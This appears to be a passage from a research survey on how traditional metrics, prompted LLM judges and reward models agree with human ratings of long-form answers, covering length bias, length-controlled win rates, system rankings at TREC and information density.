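The most likely explanation is that these rows report a single correlation over the pooled answers of all seven models. Xian and colleagues describe correlations "across the entire dataset". *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this global grouping and distinguishes it from computing a correlation for each system and averaging the results.

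Pooling answers from different models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose people rate three answers from model A at 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and a metric scores them 20, 21 and 22. People rate three longer answers from model B at 6, 7 and 8, and the metric scores them 14, 15 and 16. The metric ranks each model's answers in the same order as people do, so the correlation within each model is 1. With all six answers pooled, Spearman's rho is −0.54, because the metric scores every answer from the better model below every answer from the worse one.

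Something like this probably happened on ANTIQUE. If the models that people preferred also wrote longer answers, ROUGE-L and BERTScore would give those models lower scores, which would push the metrics' pooled correlations below zero. Pooling would raise the correlation of a judge that scored the better models higher. A judge could even get a high pooled correlation by giving every answer from a model the same score, although it would then fail to separate that model's good answers from its bad ones.

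Gao and colleagues compared 12 ways of computing correlations on 30 sets of human ratings and found that pooled Pearson correlations distinguished best between metrics and produced the most stable rankings. But pooled correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses a similar problem in translation, where metrics correlated with human judgment at up to 0.9 across many systems but sometimes negatively among the best four.

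The reversal between question types appears in both calculations. With the ordinary means, the fine-grained judge's lead on ANTIQUE shrinks from 93 points to 65, and ROUGE-L's lead on WikiEval grows from 7 to 11. Neither calculation tests whether an evaluator can pick the better of two answers to the same question. Each correlation is calculated across one model's answers to different questions, so an evaluator can do well by recognising which questions were hard for that model.

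### Longer answers pull the families apart

Xian and colleagues divided the answers into five equal groups by length. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer, much as the padded answer earlier had a lower F1 score than the terse one. On ASQA and WikiEval, the Claude 3.5 judge gave longer answers higher scores. The GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 judges gave about the same average score across lengths, but gave long answers fewer low scores. On ANTIQUE, scores from both judges and people rose with length, but the judges' scores rose more steeply.

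According to the paper's introduction, judges show no significant length bias, but according to its conclusion, they tend to favour longer answers. The conclusion fits the results better. Longer answers may be better, so higher scores for them wouldn't prove a bias on their own, but the judges' scores rose more with length than people's ratings of the same answers did.

Newer studies suggest that the size of the length bias depends on the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more often, but two small models chose it slightly less often than people. When people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The judges in Jahan and colleagues' study also tended to pick the longer answer when they erred.

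*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content more directly. Five judges compared 50 answers with versions that were about 2.8 times as long and meant to be equally good. They also compared 25 complete answers with cut-off copies. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer version |
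|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the two negative scores are too close to zero to show a preference for shorter answers. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut-off one in at least 88% of cases, so even the judges that did not favor padding rewarded the content that the cut-off answers lacked.

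Answer length hardly matters in some settings. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared scores from a panel of judges with scores from a panel of people on questions about software repositories. Length explained only 3% of the variation in the gap between the two panels' scores, and the scores correlated at about 0.92 or higher for short, medium and long answers. Judges can usually check answers to questions about code, so length may influence them less.

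In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings of eight answers, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The effect of self-preference, judges' tendency to favor their own answers, was slightly smaller at 1.22 places. No people ranked the answers, so some of the gain from length may be because longer answers were better.

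### Rare words and prompt wording

Word rarity, like length, separates the families. Xian and colleagues calculated how rare each answer's words were on average, using inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that occur in fewer texts. On ANTIQUE and WikiEval, human ratings had no clear link to rarity. ROUGE-L and BERTScore varied with it, while GPT-4o and Gemini stayed closer to the human pattern. With the fine-grained prompt, however, GPT-4o tended to favour answers with rarer words. The average doesn't show whether a rare word is a technical term that the question needs or just a showy synonym.

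The judge's prompt also affects its scores. On ASQA, a short prompt produced more scores above 4 than longer ones did. Xian and colleagues then built nine prompts from four parts: the task, a description of the dataset, the output format and the scoring criteria. They measured how much each prompt changed the Kendall correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings. The starting average appears to be 0.44.

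The content of the prompt affected the correlation more than the order of its parts. The five prompts with all four parts in full raised the correlation by 0.09 to 0.12, depending on the order. Shortening the criteria or leaving out the dataset description reduced the gain to 0.08, and leaving out either the task or the criteria reduced it to about 0.06.

No prompt was best for every model's answers. On answers from Mistral-7B, all nine prompts did worse than the starting point, by 0.06 to 0.17. Changing the prompt can therefore help one model and hurt another in the same comparison, even if it improves agreement with people on average.

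### Removing length by regression

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known correction for answer length. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports the model's win rate. The baseline's win rate against its usual answers is 50% by definition. It fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

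Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$,

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the models' general quality. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. The last term accounts for how hard the instruction is. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

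Suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Leaving aside the instruction term, the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or 69%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, so in this regression the extra length adds 14 percentage points.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same three prompts. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). In the corrected ranking, one version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, and a small open model with longer answers fell 12.

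The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model has given both long and short answers, which the regression needs to estimate how length affects that model's win rate. If a model always writes twice as much as the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate its win rate at equal length.

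Regression remains a standard way to adjust for length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains that Arena-Hard-v2 fits a term for relative length together with the models' strengths. *Play Favorites* (2025) fits a separate length term for each judge. It finds that judges' scores rise with length, but that adjusting for this barely changes their bias towards their own answers.

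A separate length term for each judge makes sense because length affects some judges' scores more than others'. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), length explained 43% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for creative ideas and about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rubric designed to control for length weakened the link between length and score but did not remove it.

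### When length carries content

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the information that longer answers carry. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions under different prompts. Its detailed answers beat its normal ones, which beat its concise ones. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost to the normal ones, as did the normal answer pasted three times, so length alone wasn't enough to win. They measure information by entropy, which reflects how varied the text is but not whether it is relevant or true.

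They also collected human preferences, and the comparison is awkward for length control:

| Prompt to GPT-4 | Human win rate (%) | Judge, raw (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human ones. Length control moved all three further from the human rates and swapped the top two. This doesn't refute length control's higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, because that comparison covers 38 different models, some of them probably tuned to write at length. Here one model wrote all the answers, and much of the extra length was content that people wanted.

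Trained judges show the same pattern. Ten reward models gave an average score of 1.2 to GPT-4's concise answers, 3.2 to its normal ones and 4.1 to its detailed ones, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. People preferred the detailed answers too, so this ranking alone isn't evidence of bias.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that verdicts on pairs can't settle how much of a preference is bias. Let each answer have its own quality $\theta$ and a feature $x$, such as its length, and let $c$ be the judge's bias towards that feature. Then

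$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the judge's preference for the answer it sees first. Take a long answer with $x = 1$ and a short one with $x = 0$. If the long one is better by 1 and the judge is unbiased, the quality and length terms add up to 1. If the answers are equally good and $c = 1$, they also add up to 1. Every verdict is equally likely in the two cases, so collecting more verdicts doesn't help.

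A program that fits this model will still report a value for $c$, but the value comes from the program's built-in assumptions, usually that quality and length are unrelated. AlpacaEval's regression avoids this exact problem because it has one quality term per language model, and each language model's answers vary in length. It still needs a similar assumption, because if a language model writes more on the questions it answers best, the regression will count some of that higher quality as length bias.

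Whether correcting for length helps depends on the task. On one group of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks more impressive, correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%, although Xu, Zeng and colleagues used human labels to fit the correction. On news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the method found 52% of the best summaries before a correction made without labels and 43% after it.

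The kind of extra text also matters. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the one with added authoritative-sounding clauses, but it marked down obvious filler. In a test with 15 judges, correcting for the authoritative-sounding clauses helped five cheaper models considerably. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, found 82% of the best answers with the correction, up from 50%. Most of the strongest judges already found all the best answers without it.

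Researchers can get the missing information by writing the same content at two lengths. When a judge compares the two versions, the quality terms cancel, leaving only $c$ and the position effect. A safeguard that takes less work is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more trusted verdicts per set of answers, this rule never applied the correction where length reflected real quality, but even with 40 it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

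Length can also confound people's preferences. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers had annotators judge again after reversing the lengths, but still couldn't separate length bias from a preference for substance.

### Does length control bring the families closer?

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a check that could help answer this. It compares a judge's ordinary correlation with people to a partial correlation, which removes whatever both sets of scores share with length. For scores $u$ and $v$ and length $\ell$,

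$$r_{uv \cdot \ell} = \frac{r_{uv} - r_{u\ell}\, r_{v\ell}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{u\ell}^2)(1 - r_{v\ell}^2)}}.$$

The same formula works for two evaluators. Suppose ROUGE-L correlates with answer length at −0.5, a judge correlates with length at +0.5, and the two correlate with each other at 0.1. Their partial correlation, controlling for length, is (0.1 + 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47, so they agree much more than the raw correlation suggests. Suppose also that human ratings correlate with length at +0.5 and with the judge at 0.6. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between the judge and the human ratings to (0.6 − 0.25)/0.75, which is also 0.47.

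The numbers are invented, but the directions match what Xian and colleagues found on ANTIQUE. Where metric scores fall with length and judge scores rise, controlling for length should make the two agree more. If people also rate longer answers higher, it will reduce the judge's agreement with people. Some of that lost agreement may come from a shared bias toward long answers, and some may come from credit for facts that the shorter answers lacked. None of these studies reports the calculation for a metric and a judge on the same long answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

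Comparing only answers of similar length avoids the subtraction. When Hu and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's fixed baseline answers with ones in the same length range as the model's, the judge's win rates came within about 1 point of the human ones. Traditional metrics would also benefit, because ROUGE-1 recall and F1 always rank two answers of equal length the same way. Both scores then depend only on the number of shared words. But this design excludes comparisons between a short answer and a much longer one, where the families disagree most and where choosing the shorter answer would save a reader the most time.

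## Ranking whole systems instead of single answers

Developers mostly use evaluators to find out which model is better, so disagreements over single answers may not matter to them if averaging cancels them out. But averaging doesn't remove biases towards particular systems, so whether traditional metrics, prompted judges and trained judges rank models the same way depends on which systems their errors favour.

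### From answer scores to a ranking

The simplest way to rank systems is by mean score. Another is by win rate, which is how often a system's answer outscores another system's answer to the same question. Suppose system A scores 7, 7, 7 and 1 on four questions, and system B scores 6 on all four. A wins on three of the four questions, but B has the higher mean (6 against 5.5) because the mean reflects how badly A failed on the last question.

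A Bradley–Terry fit is useful when systems have faced different opponents. If A beats a system of strength 1 in 70% of comparisons, A's strength is about 2.3. If B beats a system of strength 4 in 60% of comparisons, B's strength is 6, so B ranks first despite its lower win rate. When every system meets every other equally often and there are no ties, the fit gives the same order as counting wins.

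None of these methods removes a judge's errors. Let $\theta$ be the share of comparisons with a fixed baseline that a system really wins, and leave ties aside. If the judge recognises a share $q_1$ of the system's wins and a share $q_0$ of its losses, the measured win rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

Suppose A really wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 50%, and the judge recognises 80% of wins and 70% of losses for both. The measured win rates are 60% and 55%, so the gap is halved but the order is right. Now suppose the judge is biased towards B's style, so that it recognises 90% of B's wins and only 60% of its losses. B's measured win rate rises to 65%, above A's. The judge is right on 76% of A's comparisons and 75% of B's, so the problem can't be detected from its accuracy.

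*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found the same effect in *Chatbot Arena* data, where the judge's raw verdicts gave biased win rates and could change the ranking of models. A correction fitted on the 10% of the data set aside for calibration brought the average bias towards zero.

According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that treats every system alike guarantees a correct ranking only when there are two score levels. Suppose there are three levels, and a judge correctly gives bad answers 1 and good answers 3 but gives fair answers 1 instead of 2. A system whose answers are all fair then gets a mean of 1 instead of 2. A system with 60% bad and 40% good answers gets the correct mean of 1.8, so it wrongly ranks first.

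### Prompted judges and reward models as rankers

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, ran the largest direct comparison of trained and prompted judges as rankers of systems. They collected answers from 63 systems to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and had 48 judges score all of them, producing about 1.5 million scores. Eight judges were reward models. The other 40 came from prompting ten general models in four ways: for a number from 0 to 100, a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", a yes or no on whether the answer was good (scored by the probability of "yes"), and a comparison with GPT-4's answer. The human ranking came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes and covered 59 of the systems.

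The best prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal labels, had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking. The best reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 0.82 with about a ninth of the parameters. When a Bradley–Terry model was fitted for every judge, the eight reward models averaged 0.74 and the 40 prompted judges 0.72, so the two types of judge ranked systems about equally well.

They must also have ranked the systems fairly similarly. With the Bradley–Terry fit, the best judge from each family ordered about 9% of pairs differently from the human ranking. These judges could therefore differ from each other on at most about 18% of pairs, which makes their tau at least 0.64. In LFQA-E, by contrast, a Skywork reward model and GPT-4o agreed on single English answers no more often than chance. A newer Skywork model had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking in JuStRank. The questions differ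 too, so averaging over many answers may not explain the whole contrast.

The prompt affected the ranking considerably. Prompts that asked for numbers or labels gave average taus of 0.75 and 0.74, compared with 0.71 for comparisons with GPT-4 and 0.68 for yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o, however, did best with comparisons. A judge's accuracy on RewardBench's answer pairs only partly predicted how well it ranked systems.

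How the scores were combined made little difference on average but could matter a lot for an individual judge. Mistral Large with the yes-or-no prompt had a tau of 0.73 when Gera and colleagues averaged its scores and 0.37 when they used a Bradley–Terry fit. Scores from this prompt tend to be very close to 0 or 1. A Bradley–Terry fit counts 0.9999 against 0.9998 as a full win, while such a small difference barely changes the mean.

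JuStRank does not include traditional metrics, and there is little evidence on how they rank many systems by long answers. Xian and colleagues' pooled results for ANTIQUE suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore may rank systems quite differently from prompted and trained judges when good models write longer answers.

### Decisiveness and bias

Many judges exaggerate the difference between strong and weak systems. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues measure this decisiveness by fitting a cumulative beta distribution, with both parameters equal to $\alpha$, that maps human win rates to the judge's. At $\alpha = 1$, the judge's win rates match the human ones. At $\alpha = 5$, a human win rate of 60% becomes 73%, and 70% becomes 90%. Values below 1 mean that the judge separates systems less than people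 do.

A more decisive judge needs fewer questions to rank two systems correctly. With 25 independent questions, a 73% win rate puts the better system first about 99% of the time, compared with 85% for a 60% win rate. Some of this decisiveness may arise because the calculation leaves out ties. A judge with five labels ties often, leaving only the comparisons where it found a clear difference. Gera and colleagues add that the human votes came from many people with different tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%.

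Bias is a separate matter. For system $a$, it is the average difference between the judge's win rates $W^{J}$ and the human win rates $W^{H}$ against the other systems, after the fitted curve $F_\alpha$ has allowed for decisiveness:

$$B_a = \text{mean}_b\big(W^{J}(a,b) - F_\alpha(W^{H}(a,b))\big).$$

The standard deviation of $B_a$ across systems, $\delta$, summarises how unevenly a judge treats them.

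| Judge | Kind | Tau with people | Decisiveness $\alpha$ | Bias $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, labels | Prompted | 0.82 | 4.8 | 0.079 |
| GPT-4o, comparisons | Prompted | 0.81 | 3.1 | 0.085 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, labels | Prompted | 0.77 | 5.5 | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | Prompted | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.061 |
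| Eurus-RM-7B | Reward model | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.138 |
| Mistral Large, yes or no | Prompted | 0.37 | 1.2 | 0.123 |

Reward models and prompted judges differ more in decisiveness ($\alpha$) than in bias ($\delta$). All eight reward models have an $\alpha$ between 1.4 and 2.5, while several prompted judges exceed 4. The average $\delta$ is about 0.10 for both families. Across all 48 judges, less biased judges ranked systems better (a correlation of −0.56 between $\delta$ and tau), and so did more decisive ones (0.55 between $\alpha$ and tau).

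Most of the judges shared some biases. They scored Athene-70B so generously that many ranked it first, and their median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, compared with 27th among people. Someone without the human votes could easily take the judges' agreement on Athene as strong evidence of its quality. However, the people and the judges saw different prompts, though these were chosen to be similar, so part of the reason Athene ranked higher with the judges may be that it was better suited to Arena-Hard.

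Judges' preference for their own model was less consistent. Of 20 combinations of model and prompt, only four showed a significant self-preference, and three of those used Llama-3-70B. When the same model was the only judge in *Decentralized Arena* (2025), it ranked itself first and a related fine-tuned model second.

### Large gaps make agreement easy

Researchers in summarisation and translation noticed years ago that the choice of systems can make a metric look reliable. Peyrard (2019) showed in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* that metrics which agree on middling summaries can disagree strongly on high-scoring ones.

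A single very bad system can have a similar effect. In translation from English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn removed two outliers in *Tangled up in BLEU*, and the correlation fell to −0.01. BLEU's correlation for English to Kazakh also fell, from 0.85 to 0.58. Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. Removing one from the Gujarati to English systems raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored that system too high.

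These are Pearson correlations, which are especially sensitive to extreme values, but a rank correlation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 24 systems are split evenly into poor, average and good groups. An evaluator recognises the groups perfectly but orders the systems within each group at random. It gets all 192 pairs from different groups right and, on average, half of the 84 pairs within groups, for an average tau of 192/276, or 0.70. Two such evaluators would also have an average tau of 0.70 with each other, although neither could help a developer choose between two good systems. JuStRank's taus of 0.7 to 0.8 may be partly due to this effect, since its 63 systems range widely in quality.

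Mathur and colleagues doubt that high quality itself makes systems hard to rank. They computed correlations for successive groups of four or eight systems, from the worst to the best, and found that the correlations were unstable throughout, with no consistent trend. Small groups of similar systems are hard to rank at any level of quality.

Small differences in a metric's score are also weak evidence of which system people prefer. When two systems' BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in quality for more than half of the pairs. When the scores differed by 3 to 5 points, people still saw no significant difference for about a quarter of the pairs.

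Deutsch and colleagues found that summarization systems fall into much the same three groups as in the example, about 5 ROUGE points apart. They propose computing tau only on pairs of systems whose scores differ by a realistic margin. BERTScore did much worse on this measure than on the usual one. Human rankings from two samples of up to 100 documents had a tau of at most about 0.80–0.85 with each other, so a metric's disagreement with people may partly be due to noise in the human scores.

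In Xian and colleagues' study, model rankings based on long answers were less stable on the dataset where average scores were closer together. GPT-4o scored ten models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. On ASQA, the models' average scores at temperature 0 ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, and no model changed rank. On WikiEval, they ranged only from 6.60 to 8.62, and some models moved up to two places from their temperature 0 ranks. GPT-4o's own answers ranked fourth at temperature 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7.

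Besides the narrower range, the number of questions may also explain this, because ASQA had 500 and WikiEval 50. Averages over fewer questions vary more, and temperature changed the scores by up to 0.40 on WikiEval but at most 0.10 on ASQA. Six of the models were within 0.40 of one another on WikiEval, so shifts of that size could easily reorder them. Even so, only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, which gives a tau of 0.82. The choice of questions mattered far more for Mistral-7B, which came last on ASQA and third on WikiEval.

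### Long answers at TREC

The best recent evidence on ranking systems by long answers comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition run by the US standards agency NIST. In its retrieval-augmented generation track, systems find documents and write a cited answer from them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 105 complex questions and answers of up to 400 words. The main score is the average share of essential points that an answer fully supports.

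NIST assessors checked the answers of 20 submitted systems to 22 of the questions by hand. Language models also scored them, with varying amounts of human help. The tau-b values below measure agreement between the automatic and manual rankings, based on published scores rounded to two decimals. "Best" means best by the manual scores.

| What the language models did | Ten best systems | 18 best systems |
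|---|---|---|
| Chose relevant documents, wrote key points, checked answers | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Wrote key points, checked answers | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Checked answers against key points that people had edited | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Agreement is lower among the ten best systems in every row. Adding the two weakest systems, which every method puts at the bottom, raises the tau-b for 18 systems from 0.73 to 0.78 in the middle row and from 0.80 to 0.84 in the last. The left column is therefore more useful to a developer choosing among several good systems. The system that people ranked first came fifth of the 18 when models wrote the key points from documents that people had judged relevant.

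Upadhyay and colleagues report that the fully automatic scores agreed least with the manual ones and that the scores using edited key points agreed most. The rounded scores support the claim about edited key points, but the first two rows differ by only about three pairs of systems, which is too few to tell which of those methods ranks better.

In the 2024 contest, too, automatic and manual scores agreed strongly on the ranking of systems but disagreed substantially on individual topics, according to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024). But the manual scores weren't fully independent of the automatic ones, because they used key points that a language model had written and people had edited. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), the tau between automatic and manual scoring was 0.89 when the manual scoring used edited key points, and only 0.73 when people had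 written the key points themselves. The first figure is probably higher partly because both kinds of scoring started from key points written by a model.

Closer agreement between automatic and manual scores on individual answers doesn't guarantee closer agreement on system rankings either. The 2025 contest also measured how many parts of a question each answer covered. When people edited the key points and sorted them by part, the two sets of scores matched more closely on individual answers, but the system rankings matched less closely. This could happen if the remaining errors were smaller but favoured particular systems more consistently.

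### When two rankings are better than one

Han and Kim tested whether a second judge makes a ranking more trustworthy. Of their 33 pairs of systems, 23 had a clear human winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each found the right winner for 22 of these and made the same mistake on the other one, so their agreement added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant verdict on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes, leaving 7 correct verdicts out of 8, but it also left the other 15 pairs without a verdict. Without human votes, a developer couldn't tell whether a second judge was removing mistakes or adding nothing.

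Haiku and Flash-Lite did well even though their verdicts on single battles agreed only weakly with people's (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30). Both judges scored Google's and OpenAI's systems higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Han and Kim treat this as a preference for or against certain providers, but people also ranked Google's and OpenAI's systems highest and Anthropic's lowest. The two judges may instead have been decisive in Gera and colleagues' sense. That would also explain why 25 verdicts were enough for them on 22 pairs, while people needed 50 or more votes on eight pairs.

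Luna, by contrast, raised Anthropic's systems by 25 points on average, against the human order. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it didn't settle on the human winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to these results.

A judge's bias can leave the ranking unchanged if the gaps between systems are large enough. In Xian and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 each favoured its own answers, yet all three ranked Claude first. If the systems had been closer, biases of that size could have produced three different winners.

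Evaluators that look different can also make the same mistakes. Mathur and colleagues tested five translation metrics, from simple word matching to a trained neural network, on 1,362 pairs of systems. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five. Agreement between families of evaluators is therefore better evidence than agreement within one family only if the families make different mistakes.

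The risk is greater when a judge is also part of the systems it ranks. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a blog post from the University of New Hampshire, warns that such a leaderboard rewards systems for echoing the judge. GPT-4.1 checked the answers at TREC 2025, and three of the 18 manually scored systems have GPT-4.1 in their names. Within that group of 18, all three ranked one or two places lower in the fully automatic scoring than in the manual scoring. This shows no sign of favouritism, but three systems are too few to rule it out.

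Agreement between two measures is more convincing when their biases are opposite. ROUGE's F1 score tends to penalise long answers, while many prompted judges favour them. If ROUGE and such a judge both rank the same one of two similar systems higher, one of them does so despite its length bias (ROUGE if that system writes longer answers, the judge if it writes shorter ones).

A modest number of human votes gives a more direct check. For 23 pairs of systems in Han and Kim's data, people's preference for one system was at least 10 points above an even split, and 100 votes or fewer were enough to identify the preferred system reliably in each pair.

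## Which family registers information density

An evaluator can rank systems well without registering how much a reader learns per word. Fan and colleagues take the low accuracies on LFQA-E as evidence that automatic evaluators can't capture "the dense information in long-form responses". But they also say these evaluators miss the core information in verbose responses. Verbose is close to the opposite of dense, so the claim needs a clearer definition before any result can support it.

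### Three meanings of "dense information"

"Dense" could mean that an answer is so crowded that a marker has to search for the key points, that it covers many key points, or that it fits them into few words. Finding key points depends on the evaluator's skill, while the numbers of key points and words are properties of the answer that people can count.

The terse answer from the discussion of ROUGE had 24 words, and the padded one had 60. Suppose the reference has five key points and both answers give the same four. Coverage is 0.8 for both, but density is 4/24, or 16.7 key points per 100 words, for the terse answer and 4/60, or 6.7, for the padded one.

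An evaluator can also rank the terse answer first by mistake. If filler makes it miss one of the four points in the padded answer, it will prefer the terse answer for apparently covering more. The verdict then matches the density ranking only because the evaluator missed a point.

### What the gold labels reward

CALF's annotators listed the key information in the reference and checked whether each answer contained it. They looked for each point's main argument and ignored the detail around it. A partly correct point earned partial credit, and a wrong or irrelevant one earned nothing. The answer that shared more key information with the reference won, so an answer with two of three points beat an answer with one.

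This rule measures coverage and ignores padding. It scores the terse and padded answers as a tie, so an evaluator that preferred the terse one for its density would get the pair wrong. The rule can also favour the less dense answer. In the white blood cell example from the first section, the gold label would rank the answer with five points in 250 words above the one with four points in 40 words, although the shorter one is five times as dense.

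LFQA-E's annotators also consider which answer stays more focused on the question. But their final choice depends on coverage and accuracy, so focus probably matters only when the answers are otherwise close.

LFQA-E is also a poor test of density because of how Fan and colleagues prepared the answers. GPT-4o rewrote the human answers to be wordier, which lowered their density but should have left their coverage unchanged. The rewriting also removed many of the naturally terse answers that a density test would need. In the Chinese half, the average answer is 65% longer than the average reference. Experts had checked that the references contain every key point, so a Chinese answer of average length that covered everything would still have only about 61% of the reference's density.

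Low accuracy on these labels therefore can't show that evaluators fail to register density. It could show that they are bad at finding key points, which is the more charitable reading of Fan and colleagues' claim. The best evidence for that reading is that humans scored well above every automatic method. Annotators took about 7 minutes per comparison.

Close pairs, weak judges and unreadable verdicts probably account for part of the gap, though ties are too rare to matter much. In CALF, most evaluators did worse on pairs where the two annotators had disagreed. The difference was moderate and reversed in some subjects, so difficulty can't explain the whole gap. A more direct test would compare accuracy on crowded and uncrowded answers while holding the difference in coverage constant.

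### How judges misread key points

Fan and colleagues sorted the errors of two prompted judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, into four kinds: failing to identify or separate the key points, failing to penalise irrelevant or wrong information, self-contradiction, and returning the verdict in the wrong format. The first two were the most common.

One failed case involves Benford's law, which describes how numbers in large data sets start with 1 more often than with 9. GPT-4o praised the first answer for noting the law's use in detecting fraud, but only the second answer mentions fraud. It also criticised the second answer for not mentioning orders of magnitude, which it does mention. The judge then stopped without giving a verdict. Fan and colleagues class this as a format error, but the judge had already mixed up what the answers said, so a properly formatted verdict would have been no more trustworthy.

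In a case about swear words, the reference ends by explaining that swearing feels good because people put so much emphasis on not doing it. The second answer similarly says that swear words have power because they are taboo. The judge acknowledged this point but gave it little weight, preferring the first answer because the second spends much of its length on social class. The annotators counted more shared information in the second. Their verdict is debatable, since the first answer also mentions social transgression, but the judge was clearly comparing overall themes more than individual points.

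A judge can pick the right answer based partly on details that the reference doesn't contain. Given two answers about how people came to measure time, a judge chose the right one partly because it mentioned the Babylonians and Egyptians. The reference mentions neither, although the prompt told the judge to base its decision solely on the reference.

CALF offers broader evidence of the same tendency. Language-model judges showed no strong preference for the longer of two answers of similar length, but they tended to choose a longer model answer over a human one, even when it shared no more information with the reference. These judges reward detail without reliably checking whether the question needed it.

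### What overlap scores penalise

Traditional metrics have nearly the opposite flaw. ROUGE-1 precision is a density, the number of reference words per word of the answer, but it doesn't depend on what the other words mean. If the padded answer's extra words explained a real cause that the reference omitted, its F1 would still be 0.45.

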